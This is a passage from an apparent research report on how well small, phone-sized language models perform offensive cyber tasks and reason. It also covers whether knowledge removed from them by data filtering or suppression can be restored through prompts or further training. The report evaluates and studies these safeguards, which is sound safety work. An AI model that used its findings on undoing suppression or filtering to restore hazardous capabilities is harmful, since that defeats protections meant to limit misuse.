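With a limit of five rounds, PrivEsc-LLM beat Claude Opus 4.7 by 78.3% to 66.7%. It couldn't have memorized the answers in this training, because the practice machines shared none of the test machines' specific file names, passwords or programs. However, 10 of the 12 test machines had the same general kinds of weakness as the practice machines.

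The test measures a narrow skill. It starts after an attacker has gained access, uses small machines, and covers weaknesses that standard security courses teach. The weights also take up 8 GB, and quantizing them to fit a phone could lower the success rate.

Muzsai and colleagues got a less reliable improvement from reinforcement learning on coding puzzles. After training, Llama 3.1 8B solved about 90% of a set of new puzzles at least once in eight attempts, but only 14% to 24% of them in most of its attempts. The paper ranks the trained model just behind o3, which seems unfair because the trained model's score covers only easy puzzles and o3's covers all 50. The paper also gives two different scores for the model before training, 35% and 10%, possibly because they too cover different sets of puzzles.

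The skill transferred poorly to other exercises. The trained model solved at most 18% of 120 exercises from picoCTF, a public collection that covers many areas of security, even with eight attempts at each. Some of that shortfall comes from the tools, since 95 of the exercises include files that the system couldn't yet process efficiently.

### Where small models fail in long tasks

Errors compound over a long task, so recovering from mistakes can matter more than avoiding them. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete 32 steps in a row only 3% of the time. If it could recognize a failed step and retry it once with the same chance of success, it would get 99% of steps right and complete the whole sequence 72% of the time.

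Small models are often bad at recovering from failed attempts. PrivEsc-LLM failed eight of its 120 runs, all on one machine whose kind of weakness the team had left out of training. In every failed run, the model identified the relevant feature of the machine but then repeated actions that didn't work until it ran out of rounds. Extending the limit from 20 rounds to 60 raised its success rate on this machine only from two in ten runs to three in ten.

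Normann and colleagues suggest that the small model lacked specific knowledge about the software involved. Gemma 4 31B solved that machine every time without special training for the test, which supports their explanation. The small model had learned a general method but lacked the details to finish an unfamiliar case. This is the clearest example in cyber of missing facts limiting a capable small model.

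Badly formed tool calls, which the software can't execute, seem to be a smaller problem. In the experiment by Muzsai and colleagues, about 95% of the model's calls were well formed from the start of training. But only 39% of the code in those calls ran without an error at first, and 56% did by the end. Early in training, the model often wrote suitable code and then made up an answer instead of waiting for the result. Other scripts tried to list every possible solution and crashed when they ran out of memory.

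Small models probably also fail because they lose track of earlier results and so tend to repeat what they have already tried, though these studies don't measure this separately. Command-line tools can produce a lot of text, and Zhuo and colleagues had to shorten long outputs so that they didn't fill the model's context window. Some small models are also poor at finding information in long texts, as LFM3-1.7B's results showed.

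Small models also need more guidance from the user. In a repeat of the Linux test, the untrained Qwen3 4B solved 42% of runs with detailed instructions and 22% with minimal ones. Training removed most of this weakness, and PrivEsc-LLM solved 88% to 92% of runs regardless of the instructions. The smallest models may fail however much guidance they get. In one part of *DefenderBench*, Llama 3.2 1B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini generally didn't take over any additional machines.

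### Why cyber may differ from biology

A program runs or stops with an error message, and a model can read the message and try again within seconds. Someone growing a yeast culture may wait days to learn that it has failed, and still not know which step went wrong.

Fast feedback helps during training as well as use. Normann and colleagues could check automatically whether a model had succeeded, and Muzsai and colleagues generated 5,000 practice puzzles by computer, each with a known answer. *Minerva* (2026) applies the same approach to threat intelligence, where many answers are standard identifiers that a program can grade. A developer can't produce thousands of laboratory experiments this way, but written biology questions with fixed answers are also easy to grade.

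Attempts are also cheap. Normann and colleagues estimate that PrivEsc-LLM costs about 0.2 cents per success, including its failed runs, while Claude Opus 4.7 costs about 18 cents. Someone with a small model can afford many failures, as long as failing does no harm.

Much of the material is public, too. Security researchers publish descriptions of flaws so that people can fix them, and competitors explain how they solved exercises. Zhuo and colleagues collected 8,361 such explanations and found matches for 150 of their 658 training exercises. Adding a matching explanation to the prompt, with the flag removed, raised Qwen3-14B's success rate across all 658 exercises from 12.9% to 21.1%, or about 54 more exercises. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also improved, from 36.2% to 46.4%, so even a large model had lacked some of the details or failed to use them.

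Small models do worse on WMDP's cyber questions than on its biology questions, even though cyber material is plentifully documented. One would expect the opposite if models simply remembered whatever was public. The cyber questions may be harder, require more work with code, or offer fewer clues in their answer options. But a model that can look things up and test its ideas needs to remember less, and both are easier with software than with living cells.

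These advantages are greatest in practice environments. An exercise always has a solution, and the flag confirms when the player has found it. On a real network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, and an attacker may not be able to see why it failed. Public documents also lack details of private systems and undisclosed flaws. Scores on the exercises therefore probably overstate how well a small model would do against a defended target.

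### The gap for very large open models

Some openly downloadable models are much closer to the leading commercial ones, but they are very large. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models (those with private weights) released 4 to 7 months earlier. During most of 2025, the institute had found a gap of 6 to 10 months.

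AISI tested the models on 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated attacks against whole networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on the narrow tasks. On the 32-step attack, averaged over 10 runs, it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but fell below the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on the 32-step attack. AISI can't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked cyber skill or because they couldn't sustain a long plan. The simulated networks had no active defenders.

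The size of the gap may change. AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large advances that closed models made in April 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports on a later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart. Kimi K3, which has more than a trillion parameters, did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading American models.

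None of this implies that a phone-sized model is only a few months behind. Even DeepSeek V4 Flash, a lighter relative of V4-Pro, has about 160 GB of weights, 13 times the memory of an iPhone 17 Pro.

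## How well step-by-step reasoning transfers to small models

Small models learn step-by-step reasoning from larger ones much more readily than they learn rare facts. By January 2025, a model with 1.5 billion parameters could beat GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 general-purpose flagship, at competition mathematics. The evidence is strongest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Small models do much worse at finding mistakes in scientific reasoning.

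### How developers make a small reasoning model

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. Language models do roughly the same amount of calculation for every token, which limits what they can work out in one go. Writing down intermediate results lets a model split a hard problem into fairly easy steps.

To make a small reasoning model, a developer has a large one solve many problems and saves its worked solutions, usually discarding those with wrong final answers. The small model then trains on the saved solutions, as in other text-based distillation.

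Reinforcement learning may follow, using problems whose final answers a program can check. A model learns little from a problem it never solves. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, it has a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. At a 10% success rate, the chance is 81%.

This probably explains why small models do better if distillation comes first. In its description of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, NVIDIA says that reasoning copied from a large model worked better than reasoning small models discovered through reinforcement learning.

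### The DeepSeek-R1 models

The best-known early example of this transfer began with R1, a large model introduced in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. DeepSeek used R1's solutions to train several smaller models. According to SiliconFlow's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B*, the smallest started as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, an Alibaba model for mathematics, and was trained on 800,000 selected samples of R1's writing. The 7-billion-parameter model started as Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

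DeepSeek compared these models with larger ones rather than with the models it had started from. The closest baseline is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that scored 13.3% on AIME. Hugging Face's *MathMind* identifies it as Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a sibling of the starting model, but Hugging Face's *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview* attributes the same scores to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model.

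DeepSeek itself reported most of the other scores in the table, in its model card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. MATH-500 has easier mathematics problems than AIME, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B baseline | 13.3% | 79.8% | – | – |
| R1-distilled 1.5B | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
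| The same, after reinforcement learning (DeepScaleR) | 43.1% | 87.8% | – | – |
| R1-distilled 7B | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0% | 78.3% | 65.0% | 38.9% |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 90.0% | 60.0% | 53.8% |

The distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored about four times as high as the baseline on AIME. The distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model has no matching baseline, but it scored more than twice as high as the undistilled 7-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning then added 14 points to its score.

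The smallest model beat GPT-4o by almost 20 points on AIME, a mathematics test, but trailed it by 16 on both GPQA Diamond (science) and LiveCodeBench (coding). GPQA Diamond questions have four options, so correcting for guessing lowers the small model's score from 33.8% to 12% and GPT-4o's to 33%. The small model was trained from a mathematics model, which must have contributed to this imbalance, and the science questions also require factual knowledge.

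Small models gain a lot from repeated attempts. When DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each AIME problem, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score rose to 52.7% and the 7-billion-parameter model's to 83.3%. Voting works because correct answers match each other and wrong ones usually don't. Voting wouldn't supply a missing fact, though. A model that has learned only that most yeast strains grow best at 30°C would give that answer nearly every time, even for a strain that doesn't.

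### How reliable these scores are

AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. *OpenR1 Distill 7B*, Hugging Face's model card for an open imitation of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, warns that scores vary considerably between runs and reports scores averaged over 64 responses per problem.

Other testers got much lower scores for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Design for Online's *DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 1.5B* lists Artificial Analysis's scores as 17.7% on AIME, 68.7% on MATH-500 and 9.8% on GPQA Diamond. Random guessing would score 25% on GPQA Diamond, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer.

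Scoring methods alone can produce gaps of this size. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (Srivastava, Cao and Wang, 2025) tested 72 models, including quantized and pruned versions. Human graders marked 81 of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to 100 school-level word problems correct. A widely used automatic program marked only 22 correct, largely because it expected a particular format. The paper used GPT-4 models as graders for most tests because their marks almost always matched the human ones.

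The 1.5-billion-parameter model probably didn't succeed by memorizing answers. It came out in January 2025, before that year's AIME, and Artificial Analysis found that it scored 22% on the new problems, slightly higher than on the older ones.

### Small reasoning models in 2026

Liquid AI reports that its LFM3-1.7B, which is about the same size as DeepSeek's smallest model, scores 63% on GPQA Diamond. That is nearly twice the score DeepSeek reported for its model and close to that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the leading large models of late 2024. After correction for guessing, DeepSeek's model scores 12% and Liquid AI's scores 51%. Each company tested its own model, so part of the difference may come from how the tests were run.

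The same combination of distillation and reinforcement learning produced the security model PrivEsc-LLM 4B, so it also works for tasks with many steps.

Somewhat larger open models have also improved quickly. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that the score of the best model a MacBook Pro could run rose from 10 to 47 in 24 months on Artificial Analysis's combined index of tests. But these models don't fit on ordinary phones. Gemma 4 26B, for example, needs 14 GB at 4 bits, which is more than the total memory of an iPhone 17 Pro.

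### The Densing Law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how fast small models are catching up. They defined a model's capability density as

ρ = N_effective / N_actual.

N_actual is the number of parameters the model has, and N_effective is the number a reference model would need to get the same score. If a model with 4 billion parameters gets the same score as a reference model with 12 billion would, its density is 3.

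To estimate effective size, the team trained small reference models with 5 million to 828 million parameters and fitted the formula

L = a · N^(−α) + b · D^(−β).

L is the loss on worked answers to the test questions, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. The team then converts loss into a test score using an S-shaped curve fitted on larger models. Reversing both steps converts any model's score into an effective size, assuming the reference model was trained on a trillion tokens.

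Xiao and colleagues measured the density of 29 open models that had been pretrained but not trained further for conversation, using five tests of general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. The first Llama, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while two models from 2024, MiniCPM-3-4B and Gemma 2 9B, reached about 3. A line through the densest models over time implied that density doubled every 3.3 months. The version published in 2025 covers 51 models up to April of that year and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

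Turned around, the law says that the size needed for a given score after t months is

N(t) = N₀ · 2^(−t/3.5),

where N₀ is the size needed at the start. A score that once took 70 billion parameters would take 6.5 billion a year later and 0.6 billion after two years.

### How far to trust the rate

Test contamination could make density appear to grow faster than it does. If training data contains test questions or close imitations of them, a small model can score well without the general ability. To reduce this problem, Xiao and colleagues left out models trained on conversations, but they acknowledge that many developers mix similar question-and-answer material into pretraining.

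Part of the growth comes from longer training. The first Llama was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, but the formula compares both with a reference model trained on 1 trillion. Developers can't keep increasing training data tenfold every year or so. The estimates are also uncertain because they extrapolate from reference models below 1 billion parameters to effective sizes of several billion. The team helped develop the MiniCPM models, so it has a stake in the result.

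The law counts a model's parameters but not the tokens it writes, so it leaves out the computation used in reasoning. A small model that needs thousands of reasoning tokens to match a larger one may be slow on a phone. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a future version should count computation instead of parameters.

Li illustrates the law with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023. But at the stated rate, a tenfold reduction in size would take less than a year, and this one took about three. In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Benjamin and Lawrence call the original paper "very suspect" without explaining why. Small models have clearly improved, but the 3.5-month figure is best treated as the rate for the best models on five popular tests.

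The improvement also depends heavily on the test. Li compared open models after accounting for size and found that scores rose by about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, 0.8 on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of the academic test MMLU), and only 0.03 on the recall test SimpleQA. The SimpleQA figure comes from just 10 models, however.

### Why a procedure compresses and a date doesn't

Long addition shows how much space a procedure can save. There are 10²⁰ ways to pair two ten-digit numbers (counting those with leading zeros), far too many to memorize the sums. But someone who adds column by column needs to know only the total for each pair of digits, with and without a carried 1, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. Each total is between 0 and 19 and takes 4.3 bits to record, so the table takes fewer than 900 bits and works for numbers of any length.

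Those 900 bits would hold about 100 founding years, at Li's estimate of 9 bits each. Learning 99 of those years doesn't help a model predict the last one. A better training method can help a model learn the addition rule, but it can't reduce the number of bits needed to store an arbitrary date.

Training data also gives a model more practice with procedures than with rare facts. The 800,000 samples DeepSeek used presumably repeat steps like checking a result or trying another approach many thousands of times, across different problems. A rare fact might appear in only one sample.

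Li expresses this by dividing a model's parameters into three parts:

N = N_fact + N_proc + N_ling.

The three parts of the formula stand for facts, procedures and language. Progress in training lets developers shrink the parts for procedures and language, but the number of facts sets a minimum size for the part that stores them. The formula is useful for thinking about capacity, but in practice the parts overlap, and nobody can sort a model's weights into these three categories.

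A procedure that takes little space can still be hard to carry out reliably. Srivastava and colleagues asked models to sort lists of 8, 16 and 32 random numbers. Qwen2.5 3B sorted 40% of the lists correctly, Qwen2.5 7B 58% and Llama 3.1 70B 97%. Accuracy fell as the lists got longer, and some models repeated the original list or added numbers that weren't in it.

### What reasoning adds to recall

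Li found that reasoning raised scores by an average of 2.3 points, but only 18 of the 30 pairs of models improved. The changes ranged from a loss of 11.0 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a gain of 17.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Li attributes most of the losses to models declining more questions when they reasoned. Gains were largest in tiers 3 and 4 and disappeared in tier 7.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, improved from 16.5% to 46.4% in tier 6. It had evidently stored many of the facts tested there but couldn't retrieve them straight away, perhaps because it first had to write down related details. A phone-sized model stores far fewer facts.

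The size of the gain may also depend on how the test works. Benjamin and Lawrence found that reasoning affected Li's estimates of model size less after they corrected an earlier version of the test. Reasoning made Claude Opus 4.6 appear 2.2 times larger before the corrections, but only 1.2 times larger afterwards.

A model can reason well and still know few facts. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that OpenAI's o1-mini scored 63.6% on AIME math problems and 7.0% on SimpleQA's factual questions, while GPT-4o scored 9.3% and 38.2%. OpenAI hasn't published the size of either model.

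### Reasoning after quantization and pruning

Srivastava and colleagues found that 4-bit quantization left reasoning almost intact in models with at least 14 billion parameters. Pruning, which here means setting some of a model's weights to zero, damaged reasoning far more. The table gives scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and on sorting.

| Model | GSM8K | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
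| Qwen2.5 14B | 94.3% | 74.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, 4 bits | 94.7% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.8% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 60.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pruned | 51.9% | 15.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.8% | 23.1% |
| Mistral 7B, pruned | 30.3% | 9.9% |

The quantized 14-billion-parameter model beat the unquantized 7-billion-parameter one on both tests while using about a third of the memory. Quantization hurt smaller models more, which Srivastava and colleagues consider unimportant because small models are already compact, but developers quantize small models too when they put them on phones. GSM8K is also easy for these models, and other researchers have found much larger losses on hard mathematics.

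The pruned models often wrote nonsense on questions outside mathematics. Developers had usually retrained them on GSM8K to repair the damage from pruning, so the models recovered some of their ability on that test but little elsewhere. Pruning followed by broader training can work much better, as it did for Llama 3.2 3B.

### Tests outside mathematics and code

School science scores give some evidence that small models have learned more than how to solve familiar kinds of problem. On the harder of two sets of multiple-choice science questions, Qwen2.5 3B scored 84%, compared with 94% for Llama 3.1 70B. But in the Artificial Analysis results, DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model did poorly on two tests outside mathematics, scoring 13.2% on following instructions and 0.3% on reasoning over long texts.

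Srivastava and colleagues also used tests that required more than solving a standard problem. GSM-Plus tests whether models can still solve GSM8K problems after they have been altered. In MR-GSM8K, the model must check worked solutions to mathematics problems, and in MR-Ben it must find and explain mistakes in several subjects. The last four columns of the table are composite scores out of 100, not percentages of correct answers.

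| Model | GSM8K | GSM-Plus | Checking maths solutions | Errors in biology | Errors in chemistry | Errors in medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84.7% | 68.3% | 11.0 | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 67.1% | 24.2 | 12.9 | 13.5 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 95.4% | 82.7% | 55.6 | 23.4 | 24.7 | 19.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.1% | 83.7% | 40.6 | 22.0 | 25.0 | 19.9 |

Altering the problems lowered the scores of the two smaller models by about 16 points and those of the two larger ones by 11 to 13. All four had evidently relied partly on familiar wording, but even the smallest still solved two-thirds of the altered problems, so its skill wasn't just memorization.

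The models differed much more when checking someone else's work. Qwen2.5 3B solved most of the word problems but scored only 11 when it had to judge solutions. On MR-Ben, it scored 11.2 at finding errors in mathematics, about the same as in biology, so missing biological facts can't be the main reason for its low biology score. Troubleshooting depends on noticing that a step has gone wrong, so this weakness could limit a small model even when the user supplies the facts.

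These models all predate the DeepSeek-R1 distillations. Newer small models may be better at checking because worked solutions from large reasoning models often include checks. MR-Ben is also only a rough guide to laboratory troubleshooting, because it gives the model a complete written solution that contains the mistake, whereas someone with a failed yeast culture may not have recorded the detail that explains the failure.

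## Supplying missing knowledge through documents and further training

A small model that reasons well but lacks a fact can get it from a document in the prompt or from further training. A document works immediately, but only for that conversation. Further training stores the fact in the weights, but it takes far more text than the original document contains and can damage the model's other abilities.

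How easily a knowledge gap closes also depends on its cause. A model usually takes much less time to recover a fact that its developer only suppressed than to learn one that its training text never contained.

### Text in the prompt

A model can use a fact in the prompt without having stored it. For example, a mechanic could paste in a page of a pump's manual and ask how often to change the filter. If the manual is too long to paste in, a search program can find the relevant passages and add them to the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation.

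Shrinking a model harms its ability to use such passages less than its ability to recall facts. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) removed weights from models of 13 to 33 billion parameters until accuracy had fallen by 5%. Models answering from memory reached that point after losing 30% to 40% of their weights. They could lose 50% to 60% when given a passage that contained the answer, and 70% when the passage gave a made-up answer that contradicted the real one. Models trained at different sizes showed the same pattern.

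*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) reports much worse results from smaller models. Pandey asked 4-bit Qwen2.5 models general questions, first without help and then with a short Wikipedia passage that contained the answer.

| Result with the passage | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to questions the model had failed | 10.0% | 12.8% | 14.6% |
| Correct answers to questions the model had got right | 43.0% | 54.4% | 58.4% |

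Adding the passages caused the models to miss about half of the questions they had previously answered correctly. They had answered fewer than a fifth correctly without the passages, so accuracy still rose by 4 to 5 points overall. In most failures, the model's answer was unrelated to the passage.

The top row is probably too pessimistic. Pandey counted a passage as containing the answer if the right words appeared in it. The collection held only about 2% of English Wikipedia, yet it had such a passage for three-quarters of the questions, so many of these passages probably matched by coincidence. For example, a passage about a French painter may contain the word "Paris" but no information about where a treaty was signed. Pandey found that dropping the worst-matching 15% of passages changed little, but coincidental matches could be far more common than 15%. The scoring was also strict, and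 a looser standard raises the largest model's score from 14.6% to about 21%.

A good reader would ignore an unhelpful passage, so coincidental matches don't excuse the lost answers. In a smaller trial, Pandey told the 3-billion-parameter model to use the passages only if they helped. It scored 12.5%, compared with 19.5% without any passages.

### Why one reading isn't enough

A model that undergoes continued pretraining (further next-token training) on a manual usually learns only part of it.

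Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Elusive Clues in Knowledge Learning by Contrasting Attention of Language Models*, continued training finished models on short biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a name and then five facts in a fixed order. The table shows how often two models could afterwards answer questions about these facts.

| Fact, in order of appearance | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
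|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 98% | 99% |
| Birth city | 99% | 100% |
| University | 12% | 51% |
| Major | 54% | 89% |
| Employer | 15% | 63% |

When the team changed the order of the facts, accuracy still tended to fall with distance from the name, so employers aren't simply harder to learn than birth dates. Attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier words when it predicts the next one, explains the pattern. Just before the employer, the models gave most weight to nearby words such as "role" and to the other facts between the name and the employer. The smaller models gave hardly any weight to the name, so they learned to link the employer to the wrong things. Larger models gave the name somewhat more weight.

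Manuals and textbooks often separate a fact from the name of the thing it describes. A page may name a pump in its heading and give the life of its filter 20 lines later. A second document can state both in one sentence, such as "The filter in the [pump name] lasts six months." Rewording also stops the model from relying on one exact sentence. Allen-Zhu and Li's models relied on exact wording, so they could complete biographies but couldn't answer questions about them.

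### What the extra text achieves

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, measured how much rewriting it takes to teach a model the contents of a set of documents. They had GPT-4 write about how the people, places and ideas in each of 265 articles and short books were related. The originals totalled 1.3 million tokens and the new text 455 million, or 350 times as much. They then trained Llama 3 8B on the new text and asked it 4,609 four-choice questions about the originals.

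| Model and source of information | Score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no help | 39.5% | 19% |
| Llama 3 8B, further training | 56.2% | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B, passages in the prompt | 60.4% | 47% |
| Llama 3 8B, both | 62.6% | 50% |
| GPT-4, no help | 51.3% | 35% |
| GPT-4, whole document in the prompt | 86.1% | 81% |

Further training gave 80% of the improvement that putting passages in the prompt did. Each doubling of the number of training tokens raised accuracy by about the same number of points. Training on the original documents alone made the model worse, and training on simple paraphrases improved it much more slowly.

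Paraphrases fall short because they repeat the same connections. Suppose one chapter of a manual says that a pump uses a certain filter, and another says that the filter lasts six months. A model may learn both facts and still not link the pump to the six months, whereas a new document about the pump and the filter can state the link outright. Yang and colleagues model this process as

share of links known ≈ p + C · [1 − Σ μ(k) · (1 − a_k)ᵗ], summed over every kind of link k.

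Here p is the share of links that the source states directly, C determines how many more the model can eventually learn, and t is the amount of new text. μ(k) is the share of links that are of kind k, and a_k is the chance that each new piece of text supplies such a link. The total share learned rises quickly at first, slows as the easy links run out, and levels off at p + C. Rewriting the source can't supply a fact that nobody could deduce from it.

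Developers who want a model to learn a whole field usually gather much more original text. Yang and colleagues report training sets of 30 billion tokens for the legal model SaulLM-7B and 46.7 billion for the medical model MediTron, which has 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions. Even in collections of that size, a detail from one paper may appear only once. The gains can also be modest. On one task, security training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score by 3 points.

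### Forgetting and the ceiling in a small model

New training changes weights that the model already uses for other things. *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs* (2026) gives an example with Qwen2.5 3B. Training the model to use software tools raised its tool-use score from about 20% to 65% but lowered its science score from 60% to 38%. Retraining it with a science-trained model as teacher raised the science score to 65% but lowered the tool-use score by 7 points. Yang and colleagues mixed general text into their training, a common way to limit such damage.

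Lack of storage space did not limit Yang and colleagues' model. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so identifying one takes at most 17 bits, and 1.3 million tokens hold at most 22 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, that is 0.14% of what an 8-billion-parameter model can store, and 0.4% for a 3-billion-parameter model.

The model's ability to learn and to understand what it read seems to have mattered more. The search program nearly always found a passage from the right article, yet Llama 3 8B still trailed GPT-4 by about 26 points, partly because GPT-4 got the whole document. Storage limits a phone-sized model only when someone adds many fields, or when low-bit weights have already used up most of the room.

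### Models trained without dual-use biology

O'Brien and colleagues ran the main test of how long a gap in hazard-adjacent knowledge lasts. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. The stricter of their two filters removed 8% to 9% of the documents, because the team preferred removing too much to missing something. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

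Filtering didn't reduce general ability. The filtered models did about as well as an otherwise identical unfiltered model on 53 academic subjects, nearly all outside biology, and on tests of common sense and reading.

The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, but after up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens (roughly 2,000 books), the models still scored low on questions from WMDP's biology section. The researchers also took models that had learned the biology and trained them to scramble their own processing of it, but further training undid this suppression more than ten times sooner.

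Suppression wore off even when the team trained the models on text unrelated to biology. Such text can't teach a model biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The same training didn't change the filtered models' scores.

Some attempts to strengthen or break the filtering gave results that reflect test-taking skill more than knowledge. Interfering with the filtered models' internal activity raised their multiple-choice scores but not their fill-in-the-blank scores. The team hoped that adding false biology to the training text would make the knowledge gap more durable, but it often raised scores instead. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models exploit clues in the questions.

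O'Brien and colleagues don't claim the gap is permanent. They note that anyone equipped to run 100 training steps could probably run thousands, and that a different attempt might work better than theirs. They expect good specialist text to be the scarcer resource, because collecting it takes money and expertise. Their models were also weak for their size, because they stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP biology. A stronger small model might learn the missing material faster.

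The gap between filtered and unfiltered models closed when the prompt included a paper's abstract that gave the answer. Both did well on the 1,000 multiple-choice questions that a language model wrote for this open-book test. Models with suppressed knowledge often failed to use the abstract, so suppression and filtering protect against different attacks. No version withstood further training combined with supplied text.

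These questions had to be trivial for a non-expert who could see the abstract. The result therefore shows that the models could find an answer in a short text, which gives some support to Jin and colleagues' view of small models as readers. It gives little evidence that the models could combine details from many papers.

### Never learned, suppressed or lost in compression

If a model can't say that the invented yeast strain grows best at 27°C, it may never have learned the figure, or it may have lost it when the developer rounded or removed weights. It may also still contain the figure but be unable to use it because of later training.

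Researchers often use medicine as a harmless stand-in when studying the difference between missing and suppressed knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They either removed whole medical documents or hid individual medical words and phrases wherever they occurred. The second method also hides medical facts in documents about other subjects. The largest models trained with either kind of filtering scored around chance on two medical exams.

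Rathi and Radford then trained the models on medical papers until they predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model did. A model that had missed whole documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens as one with suppressed knowledge, and a model that had never seen the individual words needed 13 times as many. So the advantage of filtering over suppression depends heavily on how thorough the filtering is.

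In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report much faster recovery in a similar experiment, and a way to slow it. During pretraining on filtered text, they regularly added a step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. The table shows how much medical text their 1-billion-parameter models then needed to match a model trained on unfiltered text.

| How the model was trained | Medical tokens needed |
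|---|---|
| Without medical documents | 0.10 million |
| Without medical documents, suppression afterwards | 0.15 million |
| Without medical words and phrases | 0.23 million |
| Without medical documents, suppression throughout | 2.09 million |

The top figure is 3,000 times smaller than the 300 million tokens of further training that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood, but the two experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers. A model pretrained on educational web pages can improve at that by learning the vocabulary and format of research papers, which would have been unfamiliar to it. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, far too short to contain most of the medicine the model had missed. O'Brien and colleagues' test scores better indicate how quickly facts return, though neither experiment tested free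 recall of individual facts after the extra training.

The evidence on compression is weaker. *Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?* (Hoang, Cho and colleagues, 2023) reports tests on two models of about 7 billion parameters after their weights were rounded to 3 bits or half were removed. The researchers kept the compressed weights fixed and trained only a short string of artificial tokens to put before each question. This raised the 3-bit Llama model's score on TriviaQA from 33.0% to 36.4%, so the model may still have stored some facts it had failed to retrieve. Hoang and colleagues conclude that compression mainly displaces knowledge rather than erasing it. But the best methods raised average scores by only about 1 point after rounding and 0.4 after removing weights, and part of that gain could come from handling the test format better.

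Retraining can recover more. In *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs*, retraining raised the science score of a 4-bit model with 12 billion parameters by 8 points. The gain doesn't show whether the model had kept the knowledge or learned it again. This matters little in practice when the developer has also published the 16-bit version, because anyone with enough memory can use that instead.

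### When the user already has the text

A person who has the right text has less need of a model for facts. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a model can find a passage online, its user could have found it too, so the model probably provides limited uplift. Further training requires even more from the user, who would need to know the field well to choose 300 million tokens of reliable specialist text, and would then already have a better reference library than a small model could store.

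A model can still save work for someone who has the text but can't easily use it, such as a nurse who needs one paragraph of a 400-page guideline explained or a clerk with a contract full of unfamiliar legal terms. Pandey's results suggest that small models do this unreliably, though O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test shows that they can do so when the passage is short and relevant.

Also, only one person needs to do the further training. If someone with the expertise trains a model and publishes the weights, later users get the added knowledge without finding or understanding the sources.

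## Whether facts or reasoning matter more for misuse

Phone-sized models are much better at reasoning than at recalling facts, so how much they help a person planning harm depends on what that person lacks. A small model is little help if the person mainly lacks reliable facts, but it may already offer much of what they need if they lack the ability to plan and to work out why something failed.

### The case for facts and the case for skills

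Joe Torres is a senior author of the largest laboratory trial of AI assistance so far. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, he says the models in that trial would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". If accurate facts are the bottleneck, this problem should be worse with a small model, which writes fluently but gets more details wrong. Its user could spend weeks on instructions that can't work.

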